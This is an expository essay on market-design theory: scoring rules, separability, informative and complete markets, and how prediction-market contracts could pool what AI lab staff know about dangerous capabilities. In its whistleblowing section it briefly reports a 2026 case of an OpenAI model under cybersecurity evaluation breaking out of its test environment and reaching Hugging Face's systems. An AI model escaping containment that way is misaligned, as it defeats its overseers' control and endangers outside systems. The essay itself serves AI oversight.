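# Designing prediction-market securities to reveal what AI lab staff know about dangerous capabilities

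## Securities, prices and private signals

A prediction market is a market in claims whose payoffs depend on future events. Economists call these claims securities, and real platforms usually call them contracts. A typical one pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The Iowa Electronic Markets have long offered contracts on American elections, and some companies run internal markets on matters such as sales. Traders come for profit or amusement, but whoever sets up the market (the organiser) often wants a forecast. Chen and Pennock (2010) point out in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that such an organiser may reasonably run the market at a loss, because the loss pays for the information.

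Here the organiser, perhaps a regulator, a company's board or a charitable funder, wants to know about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. It might ask whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a deployed model will cause a serious incident this year. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that regulators use forecasts on such questions to trigger oversight before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous capability. One sample question is the chance of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, given that OpenAI deploys a future model without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. AI evaluators with read-only access to the labs' code and research notes would make most of the forecasts. Abaluck also suggests internal markets, in which labs give employees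 seed money and require them to trade with it.

Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities stays inside AI labs. Staff are often the first people, and perhaps the only ones, in a position to notice a dangerous development or a safety shortcut, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. If an employee had foreseen that risk, a law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not have helped them, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. Some of the people best placed to raise concerns have even less protection, since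 they work in a voluntary capacity and can fall outside the statutes, as Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *AI Whistleblowing Law*. No statute can fix the further problem that a whistleblower needs something to report, while the alarming fact may exist only as two or three unalarming ones known to different people.

The LessWrong comment *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that subsidising markets on what happens inside the labs may be worthwhile, because markets gather public information and draw private information out of insiders, and because big political decisions have followed price movements, such as Joe Biden's replacement as a candidate in 2024. It also warns that dangerous information could leak, that people who expect exposure may change their behaviour for the worse, that there may be too little money in the market to trade against, and that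 lab staff, with better information and better AI, would grow even richer. Prices also become hard to read if traders put real weight on extinction, expropriation or strange interest rates, since, for example, nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity dies out.

The comment assumes that insiders would trade, and in at least one small case they did. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, had an open market whose outcome depended on it. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* recounts that one user saw the statement, its signatories and its release date about a week early and told two others, and all three bet heavily on "yes". This was an easy case because one person knew the whole answer, and it concerned a publication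 date rather than a hazard.

### Why people read a price as a probability

Suppose a security pays $1 if an incident occurs this year, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40 per cent expects an average payout of 40 cents and buys, while one who thinks it is 20 per cent sells. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives this as the reason people often interpret the price as the traders' collective belief. The reasoning assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average winnings but not about how much those winnings might vary.

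The economist Charles Manski objected to the loose phrase "collective belief". *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) showed that if risk-neutral traders hold different beliefs and take the price as given, the price only gives an interval containing their average belief, with the price at its midpoint. This is because such traders stake everything they have. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer risks 33 cents per contract and a seller risks 67, so the same wealth buys twice as many contracts as it can sell. Supply meets demand only when sellers outnumber buyers two to one, and the price is then at the 67th percentile of beliefs, which may be some way from the mean.

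Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet like that. In their main model, a trader's demand rises in proportion to the gap between belief and price, and the price equals the mean belief if rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs. Under other attitudes to risk, they found that the price typically differed from the mean belief by less than a percentage point when beliefs spanned ten points, which seems accurate enough for most purposes. The difference was largest for prices close to zero or one, however, and contracts on catastrophes would probably trade at a few cents. The kind of average that the price reflects also depends on how the market works. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) covers traders who deal in turn with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, and derives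 a geometric mean of their beliefs for one common model of risk aversion.

Any average of opinions may be the wrong target for the organiser, who wants the estimate that someone with all the employees' evidence would make. Suppose everyone at a lab starts from a 10 per cent chance of an incident. Two employees then each find a different piece of evidence, either of which would alone justify raising the figure to 30 per cent. Their average opinion is 30 per cent, but someone who saw both pieces would arrive at about 62 per cent, if the pieces are independent given whether an incident will occur.

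### The market scoring rule

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers, which works badly when a few traders know much more than the rest, because anyone taking the other side of an insider's trade should wonder what the insider knows. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leads to the no-trade theorem, under which perfectly rational, risk-neutral traders never trade with one another. Chen and Pennock describe the remedy, which is for the organiser to fund an automated market maker that expects to lose some of the money, so that traders' gains no longer have to come from each other. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, want AI labs, large technology firms and donors to supply this money for contracts on AI's economic effects and capabilities. They leave open how much sponsorship would be needed.

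The standard way to spend the subsidy is the market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. According to *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003), the rule acts as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as a simple payment for forecasts when there are few. That is useful for a lab, where perhaps five people understand the question.

The organiser posts an opening forecast, say 0.5, and any trader may replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced. Under the Brier rule, which is the simplest to work with, the score is minus the squared error, −(*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

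Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.1² = 0.01, and the trader earns 0.24. If it does not happen, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.9² = 0.81, and the trader loses 0.56. A trader who believes the probability is 0.9 therefore expects to earn 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.16. The organiser can multiply these amounts by any constant to make the stakes worth a trader's time.

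Changing the forecast in this way is equivalent to buying or selling a security. The trader in the example has in effect bought 0.8 of a one-dollar security at an average price of 70 cents, halfway between the old forecast and the new. The purchase costs 56 cents and returns either 80 cents or nothing. Chen and colleagues note that any market scoring rule has an equivalent version in which a market maker quotes prices, so a platform can show its users whichever version they find easier.

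The trader maximizes their expected gain by reporting exactly what they believe. If *p* is the trader's belief, *q* the current forecast and *y* the new one, the expected gain is (*p* − *q*)² − (*p* − *y*)². The trader can't change the first term, because an earlier trader chose *q*. The second term is zero if the trader reports *p* and reduces the gain otherwise. If the current forecast is 0.5, a trader who believes 0.9 expects to gain 0.16 by reporting 0.9, 0.12 by cautiously reporting 0.7, and 0.15 by exaggerating to 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

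The result holds for a risk-neutral trader who trades once and has no other stake in the price. A risk-averse trader would move the forecast only part of the way toward their own estimate. A trader who can trade again later may profit by misleading the others first and correcting them afterwards. Staff at an AI company may also have far more to gain or lose from the price's effects outside the market than from their trades.

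*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the organiser's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. Each trader pays off the previous one, so the payments in between cancel. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, one trader raises it to 0.9, and a second and final trader lowers it to 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader earns 0.24, the second loses 0.15, and the organiser pays out 0.09. With a starting forecast of 0.5, the organiser can lose at most 0.25 however many people trade, or $2,500 at stakes of $10,000 per unit of score.

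The Brier rule pays very little for information about rare events. An insider with good reason to raise the estimated chance of a disaster from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent has learned something important, but at the same $10,000 stake the expected reward is (0.009)² × $10,000, or 81 cents. Hanson's preferred version scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the same correction would earn about $140 on average. The organiser's worst-case loss also rises, from about $10,000 to about $69,000. Chen and Pennock say the logarithmic version is the usual choice in practice, and it seems better for dangerous capabilities, although the Brier rule is easier to work through by hand.

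### States, signals and a running example

So far, each trader has just had a belief. To work out whether a market pools what its traders know, we need to describe what each trader knows and how their information combines. The model Chen and colleagues use has become a standard one, and a small example illustrates it.

A company has two versions of a model, A and B, and will deploy one of them. Its engineers have tuned the safeguards for only one version. One insider, on the deployment team, knows which version the company will deploy. Another, on the safeguards team, knows which version the safeguards fit. An incident will occur if and only if these versions differ. The organiser, who knows neither fact, wants to estimate the probability of an incident.

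A state describes every fact that matters to the market, and exactly one state is true. Each of the four states here has a two-letter label. The first letter gives the version that the company deploys, and the second gives the version that the safeguards fit.

| True state | Incident? | Deployment insider cannot rule out | Safeguards insider cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | No | AA, AB | AA, BA |
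| AB | Yes | AA, AB | AB, BB |
| BA | Yes | BA, BB | AA, BA |
| BB | No | BA, BB | AB, BB |

The last two columns show the insiders' signals. In this model, a signal is the set of states that a trader cannot rule out. If the company will deploy A, the deployment insider's signal is the set containing AA and AB, because this insider does not know which version the safeguards fit. Together, the two columns make up the signal structure, which lists the signal each trader would receive in each of the four states, including the three that are not real.

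Pooled information is what the traders would know if they combined their signals. A state remains possible only if every trader's signal includes it. When the true state is AB, the deployment insider knows it is AA or AB and the safeguards insider knows it is AB or BB, so only AB fits both signals. The combined signals also identify the true state in the other three cases, so the two insiders' pooled information always determines whether an incident will happen.

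The last part of the model is the common prior, the probabilities that all traders assign to the states before they receive any signals. In the example each state has probability 1/4, so the prior probability of an incident is 1/2. The model also assumes that the prior and the signal structure are common knowledge among the traders. The deployment insider does not know which version the safeguards fit but knows that a colleague in the market does, the colleague knows that the insider knows this, and so on.

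The example is simplified. Real evidence about an AI model is seldom so clear-cut, and a mismatch between the model and its safeguards would make an incident more likely but not certain. To include this uncertainty, suppose a mismatch leads to an incident only if an attacker finds the gap, which happens with probability 0.3 and which nobody at the company can foresee. Each state must now also specify whether an attacker finds the gap. When there is a mismatch, the two insiders can no longer tell from their pooled information whether an incident will happen, only that its probability is 0.3. A market price of 0.3 would then reflect everything they know, even if no incident followed.

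Chen and colleagues give an election example with the same structure. One trader knows whether a candidate will win the Iowa caucus, and another knows which result there, a win or a loss, leads to the presidency. They can forecast who becomes president only by combining what they know.

Insiders in a market can't see each other's signals, only the price and how it moves. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes how trading could still pool their information. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells, and one who thinks it is too low buys. The others see the price move, infer what the trader must have known, and add that to their own information. Then they trade in turn, and the process continues until nobody has anything left to add. This is difficult because traders have to reason about what others know, and about what others know of what they know. With some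 securities, the process stalls at the opening price however well everyone reasons.

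## When trading pools what insiders know

The running example contains such a security. One insider knows which version of the model the company will deploy, another knows which version the safeguards fit, and an incident will happen if the two versions differ. Suppose the organiser opens a market in a single security that pays $1 if there is an incident, with a starting price of 50 cents.

If the deployment insider knows that the company will deploy A, the remaining states are AA and AB. They are equally likely, and the security pays only in AB, so the insider values it at 50 cents. If the company will deploy B, the remaining states are BA and BB, and the security pays only in BA, so its value is again 50 cents. The insider has no reason to trade in either case, because under the Brier rule, moving the forecast from 0.5 to some other number *y* loses (*y* − 0.5)² on average. The safeguards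 insider is in the same position. Each can see that the other has left the price alone but learns nothing from this, because the other would have done the same with either signal. The price stays at 50 cents while the market is open, even though the two insiders could work out whether the security pays by telling each other what they know.

The same thing happens when a mismatch only sometimes leads to an incident. If the probability is 0.3, both insiders value the security at 15 cents whatever they know, and the price stays there. If they pooled their information, they would value it at either 30 cents or zero. An organiser could not tell from the 15-cent price that the traders together knew whether there was a mismatch.

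The pattern goes back to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). Chen and colleagues adapted it for their Iowa caucus example, where both traders value the election security at 50 cents and neither can infer what the other knows. Computer scientists call this kind of payoff a parity or XOR ("exclusive or") function. Such a security pays if exactly one of two statements is true. Here the statements are "the company will deploy B" and "the safeguards fit B".

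### Agreement and aggregation

A market aggregates information when its price converges to the security's expected value given what the traders collectively know. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) defines convergence to mean that, for any margin of error, however small, the probability that the price is off by more than that margin falls to zero as trading continues.

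Agreement is much easier to reach. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate their 1982 result that if two people with a common prior take turns announcing and revising their probabilities, the exchange always comes to an end in agreement. But the two insiders in the example agree before either does anything. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this a false consensus.

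A market can reach a false consensus far from its opening price. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes two people who see the same coin toss and each receive a private digit, 0 or 1. After heads, their digits match 90 per cent of the time, and after tails they differ 90 per cent of the time. Both people put the probability that the digits differ at 10 per cent after heads and 90 per cent after tails. If they traded on that question in a market that opened at 50 cents, the price would move to 10 or 90 cents and stop there because they agreed, although the two digits that decide the answer would still be private. A large price movement is therefore poor evidence that traders have pooled everything they know.

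Kong and Schoenebeck proved that when traders' signals are independent of one another given the outcome, there is no false consensus, so traders who agree on a price have pooled their information. An earlier example had this property: two employees each found evidence that alone would raise the chance of an incident from 10 to 30 per cent. The first to trade moves the price to 30 cents. The other infers what the first must have found, adds their own evidence and moves the price to about 62 cents, which is the pooled estimate. The result also holds approximately. If no trader's remaining information is worth more than some small amount, the remaining information of *n* traders together is worth at most *n* times that amount.

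Two teams that separately test a model for the same capability might have evidence of this sort, if their mistakes are unrelated. The deployment and safeguards insiders don't, because each fact is useless without the other. Kong and Schoenebeck call such signals complements. An organiser who can't be sure which kind of evidence the staff hold needs a security that works for both.

### Separable securities

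Separability is the condition that rules out false consensus. Chen and colleagues define it for a whole set of securities at once. The set is non-separable under a signal structure if there is some probability distribution over the states, and some list of prices, for which both of these hold:

- in every state that the distribution allows, each trader's own signal leads that trader to exactly those prices;
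- in at least one of those states, the pooled information leads to different prices.

If no such distribution exists, the set is separable. The incident security is non-separable, because the uniform distribution and a price of 50 cents meet both conditions.

The definition covers every distribution, not just the traders' prior. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) explains that this is because traders may start from a harmless prior, learn from a few rounds of trading, and arrive at beliefs from which they learn nothing more. Separability does depend on who knows what. For example, a security might pay if exactly two of three statements are true. It is non-separable if each of three traders knows the truth of one statement, but separable if each knows the truth of a different two.

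In a different example, a security pays $1 if an incident happens, and an incident happens only if the model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards fail. An evaluations insider knows whether the model has the capability, and a safeguards insider knows whether the safeguards fail. If the four combinations are equally likely, the market opens at 25 cents because the security pays in only one of them. The evaluations insider trades first, moving the price to zero if the capability is absent or to 50 cents if it is present. The safeguards insider can tell from the new price whether the model has the capability. If it does, the safeguards insider moves the price to $1 if the safeguards fail or to zero if they hold.

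This works with any prior. If the traders settle on a price above zero, none of them can know that either condition is false, because anyone who did would value the security at zero and disagree. Both conditions must then be certain to hold, so the right price is $1. If the traders settle on zero, they all consider a payout impossible, and zero is the right price. Ostrovsky proved that every Arrow–Debreu security, which pays in a single state, is separable in this way when the pooled information identifies the state.

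Additive securities, another large class, pay a sum of amounts that each depend on one trader's signal. For instance, five teams might each test one safeguard, with the security paying 20 cents for every safeguard that fails. False consensus is impossible with these securities. Let the payoff be *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, where *x*ᵢ is the part that trader *i* knows, and suppose that every trader expects *X* to equal *v*, whatever they have seen. Then the average of *X* − *v* is zero for each possible value of *x*ᵢ, so the average of (*X* − *v*)*x*ᵢ is zero for every trader. Adding these averages over all the traders shows that the average of (*X* − *v*)*X* is also zero. Because *X* has mean *v*, this average is its variance. The payoff therefore equals *v* in every state still possible, and the consensus is correct.

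The security stays separable under any payoff that never falls as the sum rises. For example, it could pay $1 if at least three of the five safeguards fail, or only if all five do. In *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005) studied a simple setting where each trader knows one yes-or-no fact and the security pays $1 or nothing. They showed that the price reaches the truth under every prior if and only if the security pays when a weighted sum of the facts reaches some threshold.

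Parity fails this test. Passing would require a number for each version that the company might deploy and for each version that the safeguards might fit, such that AB and BA both have higher sums than AA and BB. That is impossible, because the sums for AB and BA add up to the same total as those for AA and BB, since each total contains all four numbers once.

A sensible-looking contract can contain a parity. Suppose a contract pays if an incident happens, by either a biological or a cyber route. Each route needs a capability and a failed safeguard, and four insiders each know one of the four facts. More bad news never lowers the payoff. But suppose everyone already knows that the model has exactly one of the two capabilities and that exactly one of the two safeguards has failed. An incident then depends on whether the capability and the failure match, and if the four remaining combinations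 are equally likely, every insider again values the contract at 50 cents. Ostrovsky notes in his lecture slides that a payoff that rises with every signal is enough for trading to pool the information of two traders, but may not be enough for more. Two contracts, one for each route, would avoid the problem, since each pays on a simple conjunction.

### Repairing the market with a second contract

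A second contract also fixes the original example. Suppose the organiser adds one that pays $1 if the company deploys version B, and opens it at 50 cents. The deployment insider knows whether the company will do so and moves this price to $1 or to zero. The safeguards insider learns from the price which version will be deployed, compares it with the version the safeguards fit, and moves the incident price to $1 or to zero.

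Both insiders now have a reason to trade. At stakes of $10,000 per unit of Brier score, each earns $2,500 for moving a price from 50 cents to $0 or $1, whichever is correct. The organiser pays $5,000 in total. With the single-security market, it would have paid nothing but would not have learned what the insiders know.

The pair of contracts is separable under any prior. The deployment insider always values the deployment contract at either $0 or $1, so the traders can agree on its price only when they all know which version the company will deploy. The safeguards insider then knows the true state and will accept the incident contract's price only if it is correct.

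Chen and colleagues repair their election example in the same way, by adding a security on the Iowa caucus. The caucus-goer needs a way to trade on what they know about Iowa, even if the organiser has no interest in who wins there. They also construct an example with six states of the world in which two securities are each non-separable alone but separable together, so an organiser who tested them one at a time would wrongly reject both.

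The organiser can make this repair only if they know which fact is missing. Here, they have to realise that the deployment decision matters and that somebody in the market knows what it is.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ostrovsky's theorem covers forward-looking traders, who plan over all their future trades and may hide what they know for a while. If the security is separable, the price converges to the security's value given the traders' pooled information. This holds under every prior and in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader could do better by changing strategy alone. If the security is non-separable, aggregation fails in at least one equilibrium under at least one prior. Ostrovsky proved this for market scoring rules and for a standard model of a financial market, in which professional dealers set prices after seeing the combined orders of informed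 traders and of "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues extended the result for market scoring rules to sets of securities.

We can see why the result holds for market scoring rules by imagining an outside observer who shares the prior, knows the traders' strategies and sees every price, but has no signal. The observer's probabilities cannot drift predictably, because the observer would already have allowed for any predictable change. The probabilities are therefore a martingale, and a martingale that stays between zero and one must eventually settle toward a fixed value.

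Suppose the observer's beliefs settle while two states with different payoffs remain possible. By separability, whatever the price is, at least one trader will sometimes have a signal that puts their estimate away from it, and can expect to earn at least some fixed amount by correcting it. The trader has this chance at each later turn. But the trader's expected winnings over the whole market are finite, so their expected remaining winnings must shrink towards zero. Late enough in the market, the trader would expect to earn more by correcting the price once and stopping, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The observer's beliefs must therefore settle on the correct value. If the price then stayed at a different value, the observer and any trader could make money by correcting it.

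The failure for non-separable securities is simpler to prove. The prior is the distribution that, under the definition, makes the security non-separable. With that prior, if everyone else repeats the same price forever, no trader can gain by doing anything different.

Chen and colleagues prove a matching result for myopic traders, who consider only the gain from the current trade. Such traders always report their honest estimate. Each report may let the others rule out some states, but this can happen only finitely many times because there are finitely many states. Once it stops, all the traders hold the same estimate, and if the securities are separable, it is the estimate their pooled information supports. Traders are therefore certain to pool their information in a finite number of rounds for every prior if and only if the securities are separable. In Feigenbaum and colleagues' setting,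 where *n* traders each know one fact and all bid in every round, a threshold security needs at most *n* rounds, and some need at least half that many. Forward-looking traders have no such limit and may pool their information late.

Four premises support both theorems:

- **A common prior.** Traders therefore interpret any given piece of evidence in the same way.
- **A commonly known signal structure.** The safeguards insider can read a move to 50 cents as "the capability is present" only by knowing that the person who moved the price would otherwise have moved it to zero.
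- **Risk neutrality.** Traders also have no stake in the price outside the market.
- **Unlimited rounds.** Trading continues until nobody has anything to add.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Ostrovsky cites a result by Iyer, Johari and Moallemi for risk-averse traders, which needs a stronger condition than separability. Galanis cites work with colleagues on traders who dislike unknown odds, who may fail to pool their information even when the security is separable. These traders do pool it if the security belongs to a narrower class, which Galanis and colleagues call strongly separable. Ostrovsky also studied his financial-market model with a fixed number of rounds. With one informed trader, the final price gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several, he needed an extra condition. He left open whether that condition always holds and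 whether the basic market scoring rule always has an equilibrium.

The theorems also assume that traders can reason about each other without limit. Galanis tested this assumption with three AI agents per market, using only separable securities. In one design, each agent knew one of three facts, and the security paid only if all three were true. The median market priced the correct outcome at almost $1 when one of the facts was false, but at only 73 cents when all three were true. This is worrying for a contract that pays if a capability is dangerous, because the market did worse when the security paid.

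In the hardest design, each agent knew two of the facts and the security paid if exactly two were true. The median market ended at 50 cents, which is no better than guessing. The original tests used small and older models. Three frontier models from April 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better on the easier designs but also failed on this one. Galanis compares this limit with that of human subjects, most of whom can reason no more than two steps about what others know.

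### Does failure need a coincidence?

The original incident market fails because the four states are exactly equally likely, and real priors are hardly ever exactly uniform. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis called such failures rare, since for almost every prior, two people who exchange probabilities reach the pooled estimate in one step. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, calls the parity case a "knife-edge example" and shows that a slightly uneven prior removes the failure for myopic traders.

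Shifting 0.005 of probability from AA to AB shows how. The four states AA, AB, BA and BB then have probabilities 0.245, 0.255, 0.25 and 0.25, and the market opens at 50.5 cents. If the company will deploy A, the deployment insider's estimate of an incident is 0.255 / 0.5 = 0.51. If it will deploy B, the estimate is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.50. The safeguards insider sees the price move to 51 or 50 cents, works out which version the company will deploy, and moves the price to 0 or 100 cents, whichever is correct. Ostrovsky notes that for almost every prior, forward-looking traders in a market scoring rule also pool their information about a non-separable security, provided they do not randomise their trades. He leaves open what happens if they do.

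So the objection is mathematically correct, but the repaired market relies on a price difference of one cent. Feigenbaum and colleagues assume that traders know the price with unlimited precision, and they list noisy prices among the open problems. Suppose other people's trades add normally distributed noise to the price, with a standard deviation of two cents. A safeguards insider would then correctly tell 51 cents from 50 only about 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than forty independent readings of the deployment insider's estimate, which the deployment insider has no reason to provide. On a thin exchange, the trade might never happen. If buyers pay 52 cents and sellers receive 50, someone who values the security at 50 or 51 cents gains nothing from trading.

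A subsidised market maker removes that gap between buying and selling prices, but the reward is still tiny. At $10,000 per unit of Brier score, the deployment insider expects to earn (0.005)² × $10,000, or 25 cents, for revealing the fact that everything else depends on. The safeguards insider then uses that fact to earn about $2,500. The problem is worse if the safeguards insider trades first, because the two possible estimates differ by only a hundredth of a cent.

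The traders must also know the prior very precisely. If the 0.005 had moved from AB to AA instead, the deployment insider would quote 49 cents for version A, not 51. A colleague who was unsure which prior was correct would not know how to interpret the move.

Conitzer points out another weakness: the first trader can bluff. If the company will deploy A, the deployment insider can move the price to 50 cents instead of 51, at an expected cost of one dollar. A colleague who trusts this signal then moves the price to the wrong extreme, and the deployment insider earns $10,000 by correcting it. A less trusting colleague would ignore the one-cent signal.

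The problem becomes less serious as the prior becomes more uneven. If the shift from AA to AB were 0.1 instead of 0.005, the deployment insider would quote 70 cents or 50, and two cents of noise would hardly matter. The organiser of a market in a non-separable security should therefore worry about nearly balanced priors as well as exactly balanced ones. The amount of noise determines how close to balanced a prior can be before it causes trouble.

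The difference in price can also be small when a security is separable. In the conjunction example, suppose safeguards fail only 1 per cent of the time. The evaluations insider then moves the price to one cent if the capability is present and to zero if it is absent. The security is separable, but the first step again depends on a one-cent difference. A second contract that pays $1 if the model has the capability helps here too, because the same insider moves its price to $1 or to zero.

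## Securities that answer the organiser's question

Separable securities settle at correct prices, but a correct price helps the organiser only if they can work out the answer from it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a security that pays one dollar whatever happens. Traders always price it correctly, but nobody learns anything from the price. Ruberry's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Markets* (2013), which expands on the same work, gives a less artificial example in which someone who wants to forecast the price of corn opens a market in weather securities only. Even if the traders pool everything they know about the weather, the organiser can't infer what corn will cost.

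The deployment contract in the running example has this defect when it trades alone. A price of $1 shows that the company will deploy B but leaves both BA and BB possible, and an incident happens in only one of them. The correct price of the incident contract is the number the organiser wants, but the two insiders cannot move the price to that number when this contract trades alone. The organiser gets an answer only by offering both contracts.

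Chen and colleagues call the property that the deployment contract lacks "distinguishing". After pooling their signals, traders could hold any probability distribution over the states that the pooled information cannot tell apart. A set of securities distinguishes an event if any two such distributions that produce the same prices also give the event the same probability, so that the probability is a function of the prices. Securities that are both separable and distinguishing are informative, which means the organiser can learn as much about the event from their prices as from all the private signals.

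Securities can be informative about an event without paying out on it. Suppose the organiser replaces the incident contract with two others, one on whether the company deploys B and one on whether the safeguards fit B. Each insider moves one price to $1 or zero, and the organiser knows there will be an incident if exactly one of the prices is $1. This could be useful when the event is a catastrophe, since winnings from a bet on it may be impossible to collect.

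This approach works less well if a mismatch leads to an incident only when an attacker finds the gap. The two prices then reveal the mismatch but nothing about the attacker, so strictly speaking the contracts no longer distinguish the incident. The organiser has to supply the probability that an attacker finds the gap, which was 0.3 in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues suggest taking it from the common prior or, if the organiser doesn't know the prior, asking any one trader and paying them by a scoring rule.

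### Complete markets

Suppose the organiser doesn't know who knows what, and wants securities that are informative under every possible signal structure. One solution is to offer an Arrow–Debreu security for each state, which pays a dollar in that state and nothing in any other. The price of each security is then the probability of its state, and the organiser can find the probability of any event by adding up the prices for the states in which it occurs.

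This is the usual form of a complete market, but other securities can also give the probability of every state. With *N* states, the organiser needs *N* − 1 linearly independent securities, which means that nobody could reproduce any of them by combining the others with cash. The probabilities must add up to one, which supplies the last equation. The running example has four states, so three contracts are enough, and they can pay on ordinary events: the company deploys B, the safeguards fit B, and an incident happens. Suppose their prices are 60, 50 and 30 cents. The deployment and safeguards contracts both pay in BB, and exactly one of them pays in each of the incident states, AB and BA. The probability of BB is therefore (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.4. Subtraction gives 0.2 for BA, 0.1 for AB and 0.3 for AA.

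Chen and colleagues proved that a market is informative about every event under every signal structure if and only if it is complete. In an incomplete market, two different distributions over the states can produce the same prices. These distributions assign different probabilities to some event, and if the traders' signals leave both open, the organiser cannot tell which is right. In a complete market, traders who agree on every price must also agree on the probability of every state. If one trader has ruled out a state, all of them have, so they have no information left to pool.

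Complete markets quickly become enormous. A question that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Chen and colleagues mention American presidential elections, which have more than 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes if one counts the result in each part of the country, and the American college basketball tournament, which has 9.2 quintillion. The securities are also awkward to trade, because someone who knows about Ohio would have to bid on contracts that each specify the result everywhere else too. Even if placing bids were easier, the theorem would still assume that traders look at every price and correct any they disagree with.

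### How many contracts one event can need

An organiser rarely wants the probability of every event, but even a single question may require many securities. Chen and colleagues show that a market that is informative about an event *E* under every signal structure must have at least min(|*E*|, |not *E*|) − 1 linearly independent securities. Here |*E*| is the number of states in which the event happens and |not *E*| is the number in which it does not. With ten yes-or-no facts and an event that happens in half of the 1,024 states, the minimum is 511.

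The proof builds a parity problem out of any smaller set of securities. If there are too few independent securities to determine the probabilities of the states in which the event happens, then two different distributions over those states give every security the same expected payoff. Subtracting their overlap and rescaling leaves two distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, that share no states. The same reasoning gives two distributions, R₁ and R₂, over the states in which the event does not happen.

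Suppose chance picks one of these four distributions, each with probability 1/4, and then draws the true state from it. One trader learns whether the pick came from the pair Q₁ and R₁ or from the pair Q₂ and R₂. Another learns whether it came from Q₁ and R₂ or from Q₂ and R₁. Whatever they learn, each trader is left with one Q and one R, equally likely, and so arrives at the same prices, halfway between those for a Q and an R. Together they know which distribution was picked, and so whether the event happens. If the halfway prices are wrong, the securities are not separable. If they are right, a Q and an R must have the same prices, and the organiser cannot tell from them whether the event happens.

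The running example is the smallest case. Q₁ and Q₂ are the incident states AB and BA, R₁ and R₂ are AA and BB, and the two traders are the deployment insider and the safeguards insider.

The formula gives only a minimum for the number of securities needed. For the running example it gives one, but the smallest set that works under every signal structure has two. If nobody knows anything, a single security can reveal the probability of an incident only if it pays one fixed amount when there is an incident and a different fixed amount when there is not. That security is the incident contract, possibly rescaled, and it fails when the two insiders hold their complementary signals. The incident and deployment contracts together work under every signal structure.

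A simple event can still need hundreds of contracts. If capability X is one of the ten facts, "the model has X" is true in 512 of the 1,024 states. A single contract on X can fail to reveal whether the model has it if, for instance, nobody has tested X directly, one insider knows whether the model has capability Y, and another knows only whether it has exactly one of X and Y.

Events that require many failures need fewer contracts. If an incident happens only when at least eight of ten safeguards fail, it happens in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 states, and the minimum falls to 55 contracts, which is still a lot for one question. If the organiser knew that ten teams had each tested one safeguard, one contract would be enough, because its payoff depends only on whether the number of failures reaches a threshold. The other 54 are needed because the organiser doesn't know who holds which result.

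Chen and colleagues conclude that an organiser must let traders express information that the organiser finds uninteresting. A regulator that cares only about incidents would have to open markets on release schedules, internal test results and which team tuned which safeguard, and pay people to trade in them. At the Brier stakes in the earlier examples, a yes-or-no contract that opens at 50 cents can cost the organiser $2,500, so 511 separate contracts could cost nearly $1.3 million.

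### Betting on combinations

The organiser can avoid most of this expense by running one market over all the states. Hanson proposed such combinatorial markets in 2003 as a way to estimate the whole joint distribution of many variables, even with few traders. The market maker keeps a probability for every state, and traders bet on whatever combination of states suits them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the usual version, which relies on the logarithmic scoring rule. If traders hold *q*ₛ contracts that pay in state *s*, the market maker has collected the change in

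*C* = *b* ln Σₛ exp(*q*ₛ / *b*),

and the price of state *s* is exp(*q*ₛ / *b*) divided by the same sum. A larger *b* means that it takes more money to move the prices. A bet on a combination, such as "AB or BA", costs the sum of the prices of its states, at least for a small purchase.

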